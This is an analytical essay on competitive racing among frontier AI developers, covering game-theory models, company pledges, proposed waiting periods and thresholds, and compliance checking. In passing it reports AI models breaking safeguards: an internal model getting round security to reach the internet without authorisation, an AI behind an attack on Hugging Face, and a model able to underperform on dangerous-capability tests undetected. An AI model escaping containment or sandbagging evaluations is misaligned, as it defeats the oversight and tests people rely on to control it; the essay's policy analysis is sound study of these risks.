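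If developer B is careful, developer A gets 8 by being careful too and 10 by going fast. If B goes fast, A gets 3 by being careful and 4 by going fast. A therefore does better by going fast whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both go fast and get 4 each, although both would prefer 8 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise from B to be careful does not solve it, because A gains even more by going fast if it believes B.

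An executive can sincerely call for slower development while his company goes as fast as it can, but an executive who simply wanted to win could say the same thing. A better test of sincerity is whether he accepts a limit that binds his own company along with its rivals.

A penalty can remove the incentive to race. If inspectors catch a hasty developer with probability p and impose a penalty F, haste reduces its payoff by pF on average. Against a careful rival, going fast then yields 10 − pF, which is less than the 8 from taking care once pF exceeds 2. Against a fast rival it yields 4 − pF, which is less than the 3 from taking care once pF exceeds 1. Care is therefore the best choice whatever the rival does if pF exceeds 2. If inspectors catch half of all hasty developers, F must exceed 4. If they catch one in ten, F must exceed 20, which is twice the highest payoff in the game.

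A smaller penalty might stop only one of the developers from racing. If pF is 1.5, a developer whose rival is careful still scores higher by racing (8.5 instead of 8), but one whose rival is racing scores higher by staying careful (3 instead of 2.5). One developer then races while the other stays careful.

Drug companies also profit from reaching the market early, but they do not usually race to the bottom on safety. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) suggests that regulation, liability and customers make them pay for more of the harm they cause. AI developers face much less of this pressure, especially over speed. Six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026, but *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) notes that it contains no penalties and no limit on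 how fast they develop AI.

### When haste endangers both

Suppose the first table left out the risk of a disaster that would hurt both developers. If one or both go fast, this risk lowers each developer's payoff by an average of 3.

| | B is careful | B goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | A gets 8, B gets 8 | A gets 0, B gets 7 |
| A goes fast | A gets 7, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

A now does best by copying B. This is a stag hunt, named after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can leave and catch a hare alone. Askell and colleagues note that a stag hunt is easier to solve than a prisoner's dilemma. No penalty is necessary, but each developer must be confident enough that the other will be careful. If A thinks B will be careful with probability q, care is worth 8q to A and haste is worth 6q + 1, so A should be careful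 if q is more than a half.

The shared danger does not restrain a developer that expects its rival to race, since the developer will face that danger whether or not it races too. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) builds a pessimistic model on this point, in which the catastrophe does not affect either side's choice and both race because they fear coming second.

That conclusion depends on a second racer adding little to the danger. If each developer that raced added danger that lowered both developers' payoffs by 3, A would get −2 by racing against a fast rival and 0 by being careful, so A would do better to be careful whatever B did. Two developers with badly controlled agents are probably more dangerous than one. Racing also leaves less time to make models safe. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) observes that much safety research consists of testing models at a particular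 level of capability, so if development goes twice as fast, researchers have less time to study each generation. But the paper does not settle whether a developer should race if it is certain that its opponent will.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two companies that can change speed at any moment while safety research advances at a steady rate. Whenever the more capable company is ahead of safety research, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If the risk is low, the companies race. If it is high, they can hold back without a government requiring it, and racing is no longer stable. At intermediate risk, they may do either, depending on what each expects the other to do. Faster safety research and more patient companies make restraint easier.

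This is encouraging only if executives agree about the risk. In the model, both companies know how dangerous it is to go too fast, but real developers disagree about the danger. A company that considers its own AI systems safe will see an ordinary prisoner's dilemma where its rival sees a stag hunt.

Gan tries to estimate how much competition speeds up AI development. His model begins when AI can automate the engineering of AI models and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three racing developers get through this period in 18 months, but would take 69 months under a common rule on how much computing power they put into research. The probability of catastrophe is 75% if they race and 4.1% under the rule. The 75% comes from another group's scenario, and Gan set the strength of competition to match the racing speed he had assumed, so these figures are not forecasts.

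In Gan's model, requiring every developer to devote a quarter of its computing power to safety, instead of 5%, reduces the probability of catastrophe only to 53.6%, because developers still gain as much by speeding up. If one developer alone slows to the common pace, its rivals slow only part of the way. Different assumptions would change the numbers, but as in the two-developer game, one developer's caution does not remove another's incentive to go fast.

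### More rivals, more enmity, more information

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of an AI race. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each chooses how many precautions to take.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| n | The number of teams |
| c | A team's capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ |
| s | A team's precautions, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete) |
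| e | Enmity, from 0 (a team does not mind who succeeds) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster) |

The team with the highest capability minus precautions (c − s) wins, so a team can make up for weak capability by taking fewer precautions. If µ is small, taking fewer precautions matters more than being capable. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if a rival's does, and 0 after a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own precautions.

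The simplest case is one where nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If a team reduces its precautions by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of an equally careful rival is worth s × e. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and its AI would now be less safe, which costs it ε/n. At equilibrium the gain equals the loss:

s × e / µ = 1/n, so s = µ / (e × n)

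The risk of disaster is 1 − s, or zero if the formula gives s ≥ 1. The table uses this formula and those for the other two cases with µ = 1, which means that skipping every precaution makes up for the largest possible difference in capability.

| Teams | Enmity | Risk if nobody knows any capability | Risk if each team knows only its own | Risk if everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
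| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Whenever there is any risk in this model, lower enmity reduces it. Adding teams usually increases the risk, but can reduce it when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to win in a large field. With µ = 5 and enmity 0.5, the risk falls from 3.0% with two teams to 1.3% with five.

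Surprisingly, information can make the race more dangerous. The race is safest when teams know nobody's capability, including their own. Knowing everyone's capability can be safer or more dangerous than knowing only their own, depending on the other conditions. At an enmity of 0.5 in the table, the race is safer when teams know everyone's capability. With two teams, full enmity and µ = 2, it is safer when they know only their own, with a risk of 33% compared with 42%.

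In Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint is harder to sustain if companies can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, because a company that abandons restraint can build a larger lead before its rival responds. *Racing to the Precipice* reaches a different conclusion about secrecy because its teams choose their precautions once and cannot respond to each other, so openness gives them a reason to cut corners but no chance to cooperate. Fudenberg and Koh's model is the better guide to frontier developers, who release models every few months and watch each other closely.

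*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) warns that if a developer shares test results before releasing a model, competitors might learn that they are falling behind and sacrifice safety to catch up. This warning still has some force because developers need to know whether their rivals are keeping to a limit, and the evidence for that may also show who is ahead.

In Gan's model, developers would slow to the coordinated pace if they all published their capability findings immediately, because none could get ahead. In practice, developers publish late and withhold some findings, and whatever they publish also reaches foreign rivals.

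### Five conditions for cooperation

Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, identify five conditions that make companies more likely to cooperate on safety. Four of these conditions correspond to numbers in the first table.

| Condition | What it means in the two-developer game |
|---|---|
| High trust | Each thinks the other is likely to be careful |
| Shared upside | Both being careful is worth more than 8 |
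| Low exposure | Being careful alone is worth more than 3 |
| Low advantage | Going fast alone is worth less than 10 |
| Shared downside | Both going fast is worth less than 4 |

The industry of late 2026 comes closest to meeting the last condition. Developers learned from the attack on Hugging Face that their own agents could cause trouble for the whole industry, and many of their senior staff now say publicly that uncontrolled acceleration is dangerous. However, a developer does not bear all the harm that its haste may cause, because a company can lose at most what it is worth and the public could lose far more.

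Trust between developers has improved more in what they say than in what they do. The leaders of four developers endorsed slower development in September, but OpenAI still did not know whether its competitors were following rules like its own. Askell and colleagues stress that both trust and distrust reinforce themselves, so a single broken promise could do lasting damage.

The benefit to developers of slowing down together is hard to judge. If they all slowed equally, they would roughly keep their current positions and have more time to prevent a disaster that could ruin them. But they would also have to wait longer for the profits from new models, and for a company that expects the next model to transform its business, that delay might outweigh the extra safety.

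A developer that waits alone has a lot to lose, both in revenue and with investors. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) writes that OpenAI is buying "huge amounts of compute while our revenue is relatively small". A company in that position has to pay for its data centres even while it holds back the model that was supposed to pay for them. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that in September both Anthropic and OpenAI were heading towards potentially record-breaking share listings. Anthropic went ahead in November, but OpenAI said it would not list in 2026 while it continued its safety work, which at least postponed the pressure from public shareholders.

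The most serious obstacle to slowing down is the advantage a developer gains by going fast when others don't. Askell and colleagues expect cooperation to be harder when the front-runners are close together, because a small burst of speed can then change who leads. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI introduced restricted hacking models within about three weeks of each other. A lead may also grow, because a better model helps its developer build the next one.

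Very fast progress weakens another reason to cooperate. Companies that expect to deal with each other repeatedly have reason to keep their word, because a rival can punish them later for breaking it. Askell and colleagues warn that rapid development could make the competition more like a game played only once. A developer that expects to gain a decisive lead within a year has little reason to fear retaliation after that.

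### How promises to hold back have fared

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before it did. OpenAI defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. Such a promise could let the leading project take more time, because it would have one less rival to fear. But OpenAI kept the right to decide whether a competitor shared its values, and nobody could force it to keep the promise.

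Altman's principles of April 2026 do not repeat the promise in OpenAI's charter (Euronews, 2026). He instead expects that OpenAI will at times need to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems before going further. The charter was still on OpenAI's website that June, so it is unclear whether the company considers itself bound by it.

In April 2025, OpenAI made some of its safeguards depend on other developers' behaviour. Under its *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company could adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Critics objected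 to the clause at the time, according to Fortune (2025). Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026.

A policy of matching rivals can sometimes encourage caution. In a repeated version of the game, A may stay careful because it knows that B will rush if A does, leaving A with 4 instead of 10. But one careless developer can set off a general decline. If C releases a model with poor safeguards and B relaxes its own in response, A then has two rivals with weaker protection than before. Armstrong and colleagues describe a similar process, in which each team cuts its precautions slightly in response to the others. OpenAI's conditions could limit that decline, but OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met them.

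Anthropic removed its pledge to pause in February 2026. In November, Amodei wrote that the company would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei does not explain how Anthropic would discover this. The promise is also much narrower than a promise to wait whenever a model's safeguards are not ready, since Anthropic could have serious doubts about its next model and still believe that safe AI was possible.

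The companies faced no penalty for breaking these promises and could change them, so the promises were unreliable whether or not competition caused the changes. Altman says OpenAI revised its principles because it has to update its positions as it learns. Both companies also delayed some of their work in the autumn of 2026, even though their written promises had become weaker.

### What the employees asked for

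In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that automated AI research might accelerate progress beyond people's ability to understand or control it. They said each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing AI development.

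The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. People this senior at competing companies rarely ask for the means to restrain their own industry, and the statement is good evidence that many insiders see a collective problem. However, signing it required no sacrifice from their employers. The signatories asked for the option to slow down later, without committing any company to a slower pace or calling for the industry to slow down now.

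John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, gave the best reason for signing anyway. He thought the statement would help establish common knowledge that companies might need to coordinate. Each developer might privately want to slow down but assume that the others don't, and that assumption is harder to maintain once their staff have jointly said they want to slow down. Schulman also wanted companies to start designing the tools voluntarily, before the government got involved.

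Developers can start slowing down without anyone's permission. Altman said in September that OpenAI did not have to wait for legislation before addressing AI safety, according to ABC News. Keeping to a slower pace is harder when waiting puts a developer at a disadvantage.

### Can a careful leader improve the race?

Amodei thinks competition can also reward caution. In what he calls a "Race to the Top", a company shows that a responsible practice is possible, and its rivals adopt the practice to attract the same staff and customers. He tells recruits who chose Anthropic because of such a practice to say so to the companies they turned down. He writes that those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this.

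Rewarding careful developers works in the same way as penalizing hasty ones. In the first game, if better recruits and more loyal customers were worth more than 2 to a careful developer, it would choose care whatever its rival did. A plausible example is Anthropic's commitment in September 2026 to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access close to an employee's. Altman called this a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same. But Mowshowitz reports that neither company has given evaluators the full access it promised, because both have trade secrets to protect. Hosting an evaluator also costs far less than delaying a model by six months, so the example is weak evidence of whether rivals would copy a slower pace.

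The main objection is that a careful leader still makes everyone go faster. Amodei accepts that the strategy works best for the leading company, but that being ahead also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic could set the same example from second place, which Amodei partly concedes. Mowshowitz also suspects that some recruits praise a safety practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which could mislead other companies about how much the practice matters.

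Fudenberg and Koh's model supports the objection. Even in the equilibrium where the leader holds back, the company behind it goes at full speed until it catches up. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) provides the only direct evidence about behaviour, from an experiment with 338 people. Pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half steps but increased their own risk of a setback if they won or tied.

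Participants were more likely to choose unsafe development when they were behind, although this result was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. Their opponent's last move was a stronger predictor, with the odds of an unsafe choice about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just made one. These findings are exploratory. Fernández Domingos and Han had planned to test whether a higher maximum risk or participants' attitudes to risk would affect their choices, and neither prediction held up. In the experiment, a setback harmed only the person who took the risk, whereas an AI disaster could harm everyone.

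Anthropic's strategy therefore both encourages caution and intensifies the race, and nobody has measured which effect is larger. The strategy is easier to defend when Anthropic's example changes what other companies do than when it only gives them a stronger model to beat. If Anthropic left the race, its staff and customers might move to less careful rivals, so leaving might not slow the others much. But that is a stronger reason for Anthropic to take part than to be first.

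### Does talk of a race help create one?

Askell and colleagues analyse companies as if they cared only about profit, but they do not believe this is true and warn that treating companies this way can lead them to behave that way. Fernández Domingos and Han cite Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh's related concern that describing AI development as a race may undermine cooperation.

How much talk of a race matters depends on which game the developers are playing. In a prisoner's dilemma, a developer goes fast whatever it believes about its rival, so calmer language would not change its choice without penalties or rewards. In the stag hunt above, each developer's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. If news coverage and executives' speeches persuade A that B has only a 40% chance of being careful, A will race. B will see this and race too, and each will conclude that it was right about the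 other.

It would help developers to know how many people at rival companies want to slow down and what those companies have done about it. Developers should not pretend that they do not compete, because an overconfident developer that stayed careful against a fast rival would get 0 in the stag hunt, the worst result in the table. Leo Gao of OpenAI described the world as "locked in a deadly race" when he signed the employees' statement, but by signing he also showed people at other companies that someone at OpenAI wanted a way out.

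## How would a shared speed limit on AI development work?

Developers that want to slow down together have to agree on what each would stop doing, when, and for how long. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that no one knows what pacing would mean in practice, and that calling for it is much easier than defending any particular mechanism. By the end of November 2026, several mechanisms had been proposed. Some would make developers stop after a failed safety test, some after every major new model, and some at a set level of capability.

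### Pausing after a failed test

In *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), Alaga and Schuett proposed that developers stop work together when one of them finds that a model has dangerous capabilities. Their scheme has five steps:

1. Developers test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails a set of tests, its developer pauses certain research and development.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause related work.
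4. Developers study the dangerous capability and put safeguards in place.
5. They resume the paused work only after meeting certain safety thresholds.

Suppose developer A finds that its new model can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus. A stops the training that produced this ability and tells developers B and C. They stop similar training too, even though their own models have not failed a test, so A's honesty about its result doesn't let them overtake A.

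Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, which differ in what would make B and C stop.

| Version | Why a developer pauses |
|---|---|
| Voluntary | The public puts pressure on it |
| Agreement | It has agreed with other developers to pause under stated conditions |
| Shared auditor | One auditor tests several developers' models, and they have agreed to pause if any model fails |
| Law | The law requires it to run the tests and to pause if they reveal dangerous capabilities |

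The voluntary version would be the easiest to start but also the easiest to abandon, because B could decide that its training was not similar enough to A's. A law would be harder to ignore but would take time to pass. Alaga and Schuett also warn that agreements between rivals might break competition law.

Under their scheme, nobody has to decide how fast AI should improve, because work continues at full speed until a model fails. But the scheme relies completely on the tests. When OpenAI's researchers told GPT-6 Astra to deliberately underperform on a test, it could do so without being detected, and a model that did this unprompted would never trigger a pause. The scheme also does nothing to slow a rapid succession of models that all pass.

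### A wait after each new model

Amodei thinks that slowing AI made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. By September 2026 he had changed his mind about the timing and proposed three steps:

1. Every frontier developer admits embedded evaluators.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
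3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, bearing in mind how hard it is to verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the embedded evaluators immediately. The other two steps need partners, and Amodei's list gives no rate of progress, deadline or penalty for them. He says pacing is meant to let companies keep training models while taking enough time to make each one safe, which outside evaluators would confirm.

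His second essay, published on 30 November, is more specific. It outlines a law that would apply only to frontier developers. Diario TI, a Spanish-language technology site, summarises its five principles:

1. A developer assesses alignment, monitoring and security each time it starts training a new frontier model or using one internally, and reports serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Regulators can block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk is unacceptable.
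3. Every frontier developer admits embedded evaluators.
4. A waiting period limits the speed of recursive self-improvement.
5. Regulators block the training or deployment of models that pass capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

The waiting period is meant to address the lack of an obvious point at which ordinary AI help with research becomes full recursive self-improvement, which Amodei considers too dangerous for any company to attempt. Anthropic has used the ordinary kind of help for years, with AI models making calculations on its chips more efficient and writing code that filters training data.

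A waiting period avoids having to find that point. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei suggests that the period last perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. During that time, a developer could not use a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve the capabilities of future models. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially. Diario TI adds that the new model could still do safety work in the meantime.

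The thresholds in the fifth principle work differently, because a developer could pass one without waiting if its safeguards were good enough. For example, an agency might decide that a company training a model beyond a certain level of hacking ability must use computers that a foreign intelligence service would struggle to break into. Amodei prefers such thresholds to a cap on computing power. He wants a qualified agency to set them, and according to Diario TI, his example is CAISSI, a US government centre that tests AI models. He does not suggest specific levels for the thresholds.

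Choosing the limit's values may be the hardest part. The computer scientist Boaz Barak wants to use AI monitoring to keep people in control of stronger AI. Mowshowitz points out in *Being Against Handoverism* that this plan needs a cap on the rate of progress, and that Barak does not know a good way to set one.

### A limit relative to people

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their proposal a few hours after Amodei's second essay. They propose an adjustable limit on how smart superintelligence may become relative to people, along with capability thresholds that require sufficient safeguards.

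For the thresholds, OpenAI suggests measuring capability mainly by perplexity, a score based on how well a model predicts text, together with other tests. To pass the first threshold, a developer would mostly have to show that people could still monitor what the model was doing, because models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable.

The limit relative to people has no such detail. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal does not specify where the first limit would be, who would check that developers kept to it, or what would happen to one that did not. It also has no timetable. According to Diario TI, OpenAI relies on standards agreed between companies and gives government no specific role. OpenAI accepts that interpreting the standards will require judgement, but nobody would have the authority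 to settle a dispute if, for example, Google passed a threshold and insisted that people could still monitor its model, while OpenAI disagreed.

A company that could demonstrate good safeguards might pass three of OpenAI's thresholds in a month and stop only at the limit relative to people. Amodei's waiting period would delay the same company after every major new model.

Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* describes another proposal, which California is considering. Recommendations from Governor Gavin Newsom would let the state cap how much computing power a company devotes to having AIs do AI research. The cap would apply every day, to both old and new models.

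| Design | When it applies | What a developer must do | What is still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated pausing | A model at any developer fails a test | Pause related work | Which tests count and what counts as failing |
| Amodei's waiting period | A developer finishes a much more capable model | Keep it out of capability research for 60 to 90 days | How much more capable it must be |
| Amodei's thresholds | A model passes a threshold | Match the new capability with better safety, or stop | The thresholds |
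| OpenAI's thresholds | A developer wants to pass a threshold | Demonstrate sufficient safeguards | The thresholds and who judges the safeguards |
| OpenAI's limit relative to people | AI reaches a set distance above human ability | Go no further until the limit rises | The distance, who enforces it and who raises it |
| California's cap | All the time | Limit the computing power for AI research by AIs | The size of the cap |

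Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) is mostly critical of Amodei but grants that his proposal is more detailed and sets more explicit limits than those of other large technology companies. The proposal is still "an early outline" rather than a bill, so it has no effective date. But it gives a figure for the waiting period, so it is possible to estimate how much the wait would slow development.

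### How much would a waiting period slow development?

Suppose a developer takes 120 days to produce each generation of models. If a wait of w days extends that time by the full w days, it cuts the pace of development by a fraction of w ÷ (120 + w).

| Wait | Time per generation | Cut in pace | Delay over six generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 134 days | 10% | 84 days |
| 60 days | 180 days | 33% | 360 days |
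| 90 days | 210 days | 43% | 540 days |

These figures are too high if research continues during the wait. Staff can still run experiments and use the previous model. If research continues at a fraction f of its full speed, the wait delays the next generation by only (1 − f) × w days. For example, if the new model would make research 20% faster than the old one, then research with the old one runs at five-sixths of full speed, and a 60-day wait delays the next generation by only 10 days.

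| Wait | Cut in pace if research stops | Cut at half speed | Cut at five-sixths speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 10% | 6% | 2% |
| 60 days | 33% | 20% | 8% |
| 90 days | 43% | 27% | 11% |

The correct fraction is not public. METR found that people still direct research at Anthropic and that the models work largely as assistants, which suggests a team without the newest model could still get a lot done. The wait may also overlap with tests the developer would run anyway. If staff spend ten days testing a model before they start using it, a 14-day wait adds only four days.

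A waiting period slows development by a larger proportion when each generation takes less time to build. If a generation takes 30 days instead of 120, a 60-day wait cuts the pace by 67% if research stops during the wait, and a 14-day wait cuts it by 32%. The previous model also becomes a poorer substitute for the new one if each generation is far better at research than the last. However fast the models work, a 60-day wait allows at most about six successive models a year to help build the next, and a 90-day wait allows about four.

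A wait of 60 to 90 days would therefore have a modest effect on the assisted research of 2026 and a much larger effect on full recursive self-improvement, which is what Amodei wants to prevent. A 14-day wait would have little effect on either, because it would still allow 26 links a year.

Amodei thinks an extra year or two of alignment work, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk. Over six generations, his proposed law would add about 12 to 18 months if research stopped during each wait, but six to nine months if it continued at half speed. Anthropic's own rule would add less than three months at best.

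### How could a developer get round the wait?

The phrase "significantly greater capabilities" is open to interpretation. A developer could train ten models, each 5% better than the last on some agreed measure, and claim that none was significantly better than its predecessor. The tenth would be 63% better than the model the developer started with. An agency could prevent this by comparing each new model with the one that last triggered a wait.

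A company could also make fewer, larger jumps in capability. With a 60-day wait for each generation, training three generations for 240 days each instead of six for 120 days each would cut its total delay from 360 days to 180. This would be less safe because staff would have fewer chances to notice a problem while it is still small. The agency could require longer waits for larger jumps.

The exemption for safety work creates another difficulty. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post by someone who works with coding agents every day, objects that Anthropic itself draws the line between safety research and capability research. Software that finds faults in a training run can make the model safer and also make the next run cheaper. An embedded evaluator could question such cases only if they had a clear rule to apply.

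Any law would also have to define which models count as the frontier. If it counted only models better than anyone else's, the leader would have to wait while its rivals kept working. The rivals would catch up, and Askell and colleagues expect cooperation to be harder when the front-runners are close together. A rule that compared each model with its developer's previous one would make every frontier developer wait.

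### What did the companies actually do?

OpenAI slowed down twice in 2026, both times after its own AI had broken through safeguards. The attack on Hugging Face led to a two-week training pause in August. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that before the September pause, an internal model had got round security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. OpenAI says it used the September pause for safety and security work, but it did not give the pause's length in its November statement.

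Anthropic moved pre-training of its next model from November to January, partly to improve the model's alignment. It says that no incident prompted the delay and that it will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, adds that the company had moved dozens of technical staff from capability work to alignment, security and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including several of its most senior capability leads. It had also fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

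The reassignments may slow Anthropic more than the 14-day wait does, because they leave fewer people working on capabilities every day. But Anthropic has not published the size of its capability teams, so outsiders can't tell how large the reduction is.

The 14-day wait began as an experiment, and The Straits Times reports that it could get longer. According to Constantin, Anthropic had said weeks before announcing the wait that it had met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. Two weeks is a small response to that, and Amodei acknowledges that it is much less than he wants the law to require.

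The companies that had slowed down kept developing AI, as did their rivals. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, the same month as OpenAI's second pause, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. OpenAI gave selected customers GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November. By the end of the month it also had GPT-6.2 Astra, which Diario TI reports had reached the High level for self-improvement. On 29 November, the day before Amodei announced his delay, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models.

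The pauses may still have had an effect. Without them, a model released in November might have arrived in October, and a delay to pre-training would show up in products only months later. But a waiting period applies to every new model, so the delays add up. Three of Anthropic's 14-day waits equal a single six-week delay, and by the fourth new model the waits would have added more time, if research really stopped during them.

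Tech Trenches also asks how anyone outside Anthropic could know that the delay happened, since they had never seen the original November date. Anthropic did tell investors, in documents filed on 26 October for its share listing, that it had recently chosen to delay pre-training by more than a month. A false statement there could have legal consequences, so Tech Trenches accepts that the company moved something. The filing makes it less likely that Amodei invented the delay for his essay, but it doesn't show that the company would have been ready to start in November.

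It is just as hard to check how much the delay hurt Anthropic. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9% on the day he announced the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Investors may have expected the delay to do little harm, or even welcomed it, but a major stock index was also adding the company that day, which forced index funds to buy its shares.

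### Is this too little?

Häggström thinks it is far too little and wants Anthropic to stop AI development. In September he compared the company to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h and offering to slow down to about 50. When he read about the 14-day rule, he decided that 85 would have been more accurate. His numbers are only a metaphor, but they fit the arithmetic quite well. A 10% cut would slow the car from 90 to 81 km/h, and a 2% cut would slow it to 88. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants by law would slow it to between 51 and 60 km/h if research stopped during the wait.

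He supports a position called SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". He argues that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay this, whatever its rivals do. He therefore objects that Anthropic will not adopt the longer wait without guarantees from its competitors.

The argument assumes that one company can delay the outcome by stopping. If Anthropic stopped, the delay would be long only if its rivals are hurrying to keep up with it, or if the decision alarmed the public into acting. Nobody has measured how much Anthropic's rivals are hurrying to keep up. But this uncertainty is a weak reason to choose 14 days in particular, because there are many options between two weeks and stopping altogether. Anthropic could, for example, try 30 days and publish what it lost by waiting longer.

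Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, welcomes Dario's essay as a step in the right direction but disagrees about how much time is needed. He and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a research group, think it would take many years of slower development to make the risk very small. They would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. They would resume only if that failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as they could without losing the race.

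Amodei's own figures partly support Lifland's concern. According to WPXI's report on his essay, American developers are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If research stopped for 60 to 90 days with each generation, six generations would add 12 to 18 months of delay. Unless Chinese developers also slowed down, a law strong enough to provide the extra year or two Amodei wants would probably end the United States' lead. He hopes to prevent this by limiting China's access to chips and to data centres abroad. If those controls don't slow Chinese developers enough, he will have to choose between the lead and the extra time, or get China to agree to a limit too.

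Mowshowitz worries that the rules would be easy to satisfy on paper. A developer could write a risk assessment that met the legal requirements but gave regulators little information, and the major developers already test their models before release. The proposed power to block a model partly addresses this worry, since a bad result could then have consequences. But his question about who decides whether an assessment is good enough remains open. If regulators have to rely on the developer's account of its own model, they may rarely find a reason to block it.

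### Why don't the companies stop?

Amodei rejects a pause because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits of AI are great, and that people can build it safely. OpenAI also considers it imperative to keep building smarter AI. It cites scientific discovery, treatments for disease and defence against cyberattacks, and argues that competition prevents any one company from gaining too much power.

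The argument about authoritarian states is the weakest of these as a reason to reject every kind of pause, because it would not apply to a pause that included China. Mowshowitz also thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests and that there are other ways to restrain China. He would like Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that every relevant party joined. If Amodei would still refuse, he is relying on the benefits of AI and his belief that people can build it safely, and Mowshowitz finds no explanation of that belief in the essay.

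The benefits of AI are a better reason to keep developing it than to reject a delay. A treatment that arrives a year late still helps everyone who falls ill afterwards, but it comes too late for the people who died during that year. How long a delay is justified despite those deaths depends on how much safer the extra time would make AI.

OpenAI writes that it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its own future, and that every frontier developer should be willing to make the same commitment. Anthropic promises to stop if it no longer believes that safe AI is possible. Neither company says what evidence would lead it to stop. Each could fix this by naming in advance a test result that would make it stop, and an outside body that would decide whether a model had produced that result.

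## How could rivals check that the others comply?

A developer that agrees to slow down will want proof that its rivals have slowed down too. The developers need a measurable limit, someone able to check it, and a response if one of them breaks it.

Rivals have to check dates for a waiting period, a score for a capability threshold, and computing power for California's proposed cap.

Promises about safety are harder to check than any of these. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because companies do not make standardised claims about risk that anyone could confirm or refute. Two honest inspectors could disagree about whether a company's safeguards are sufficient, because that is a judgement rather than a plain fact such as whether it waited 60 days.

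### Training compute

Training compute is the number of calculations that go into training a model. Anyone who knows what chips a developer used, and for how long, can estimate it:

training compute = chips × calculations per chip per second × share of that speed achieved × seconds of training

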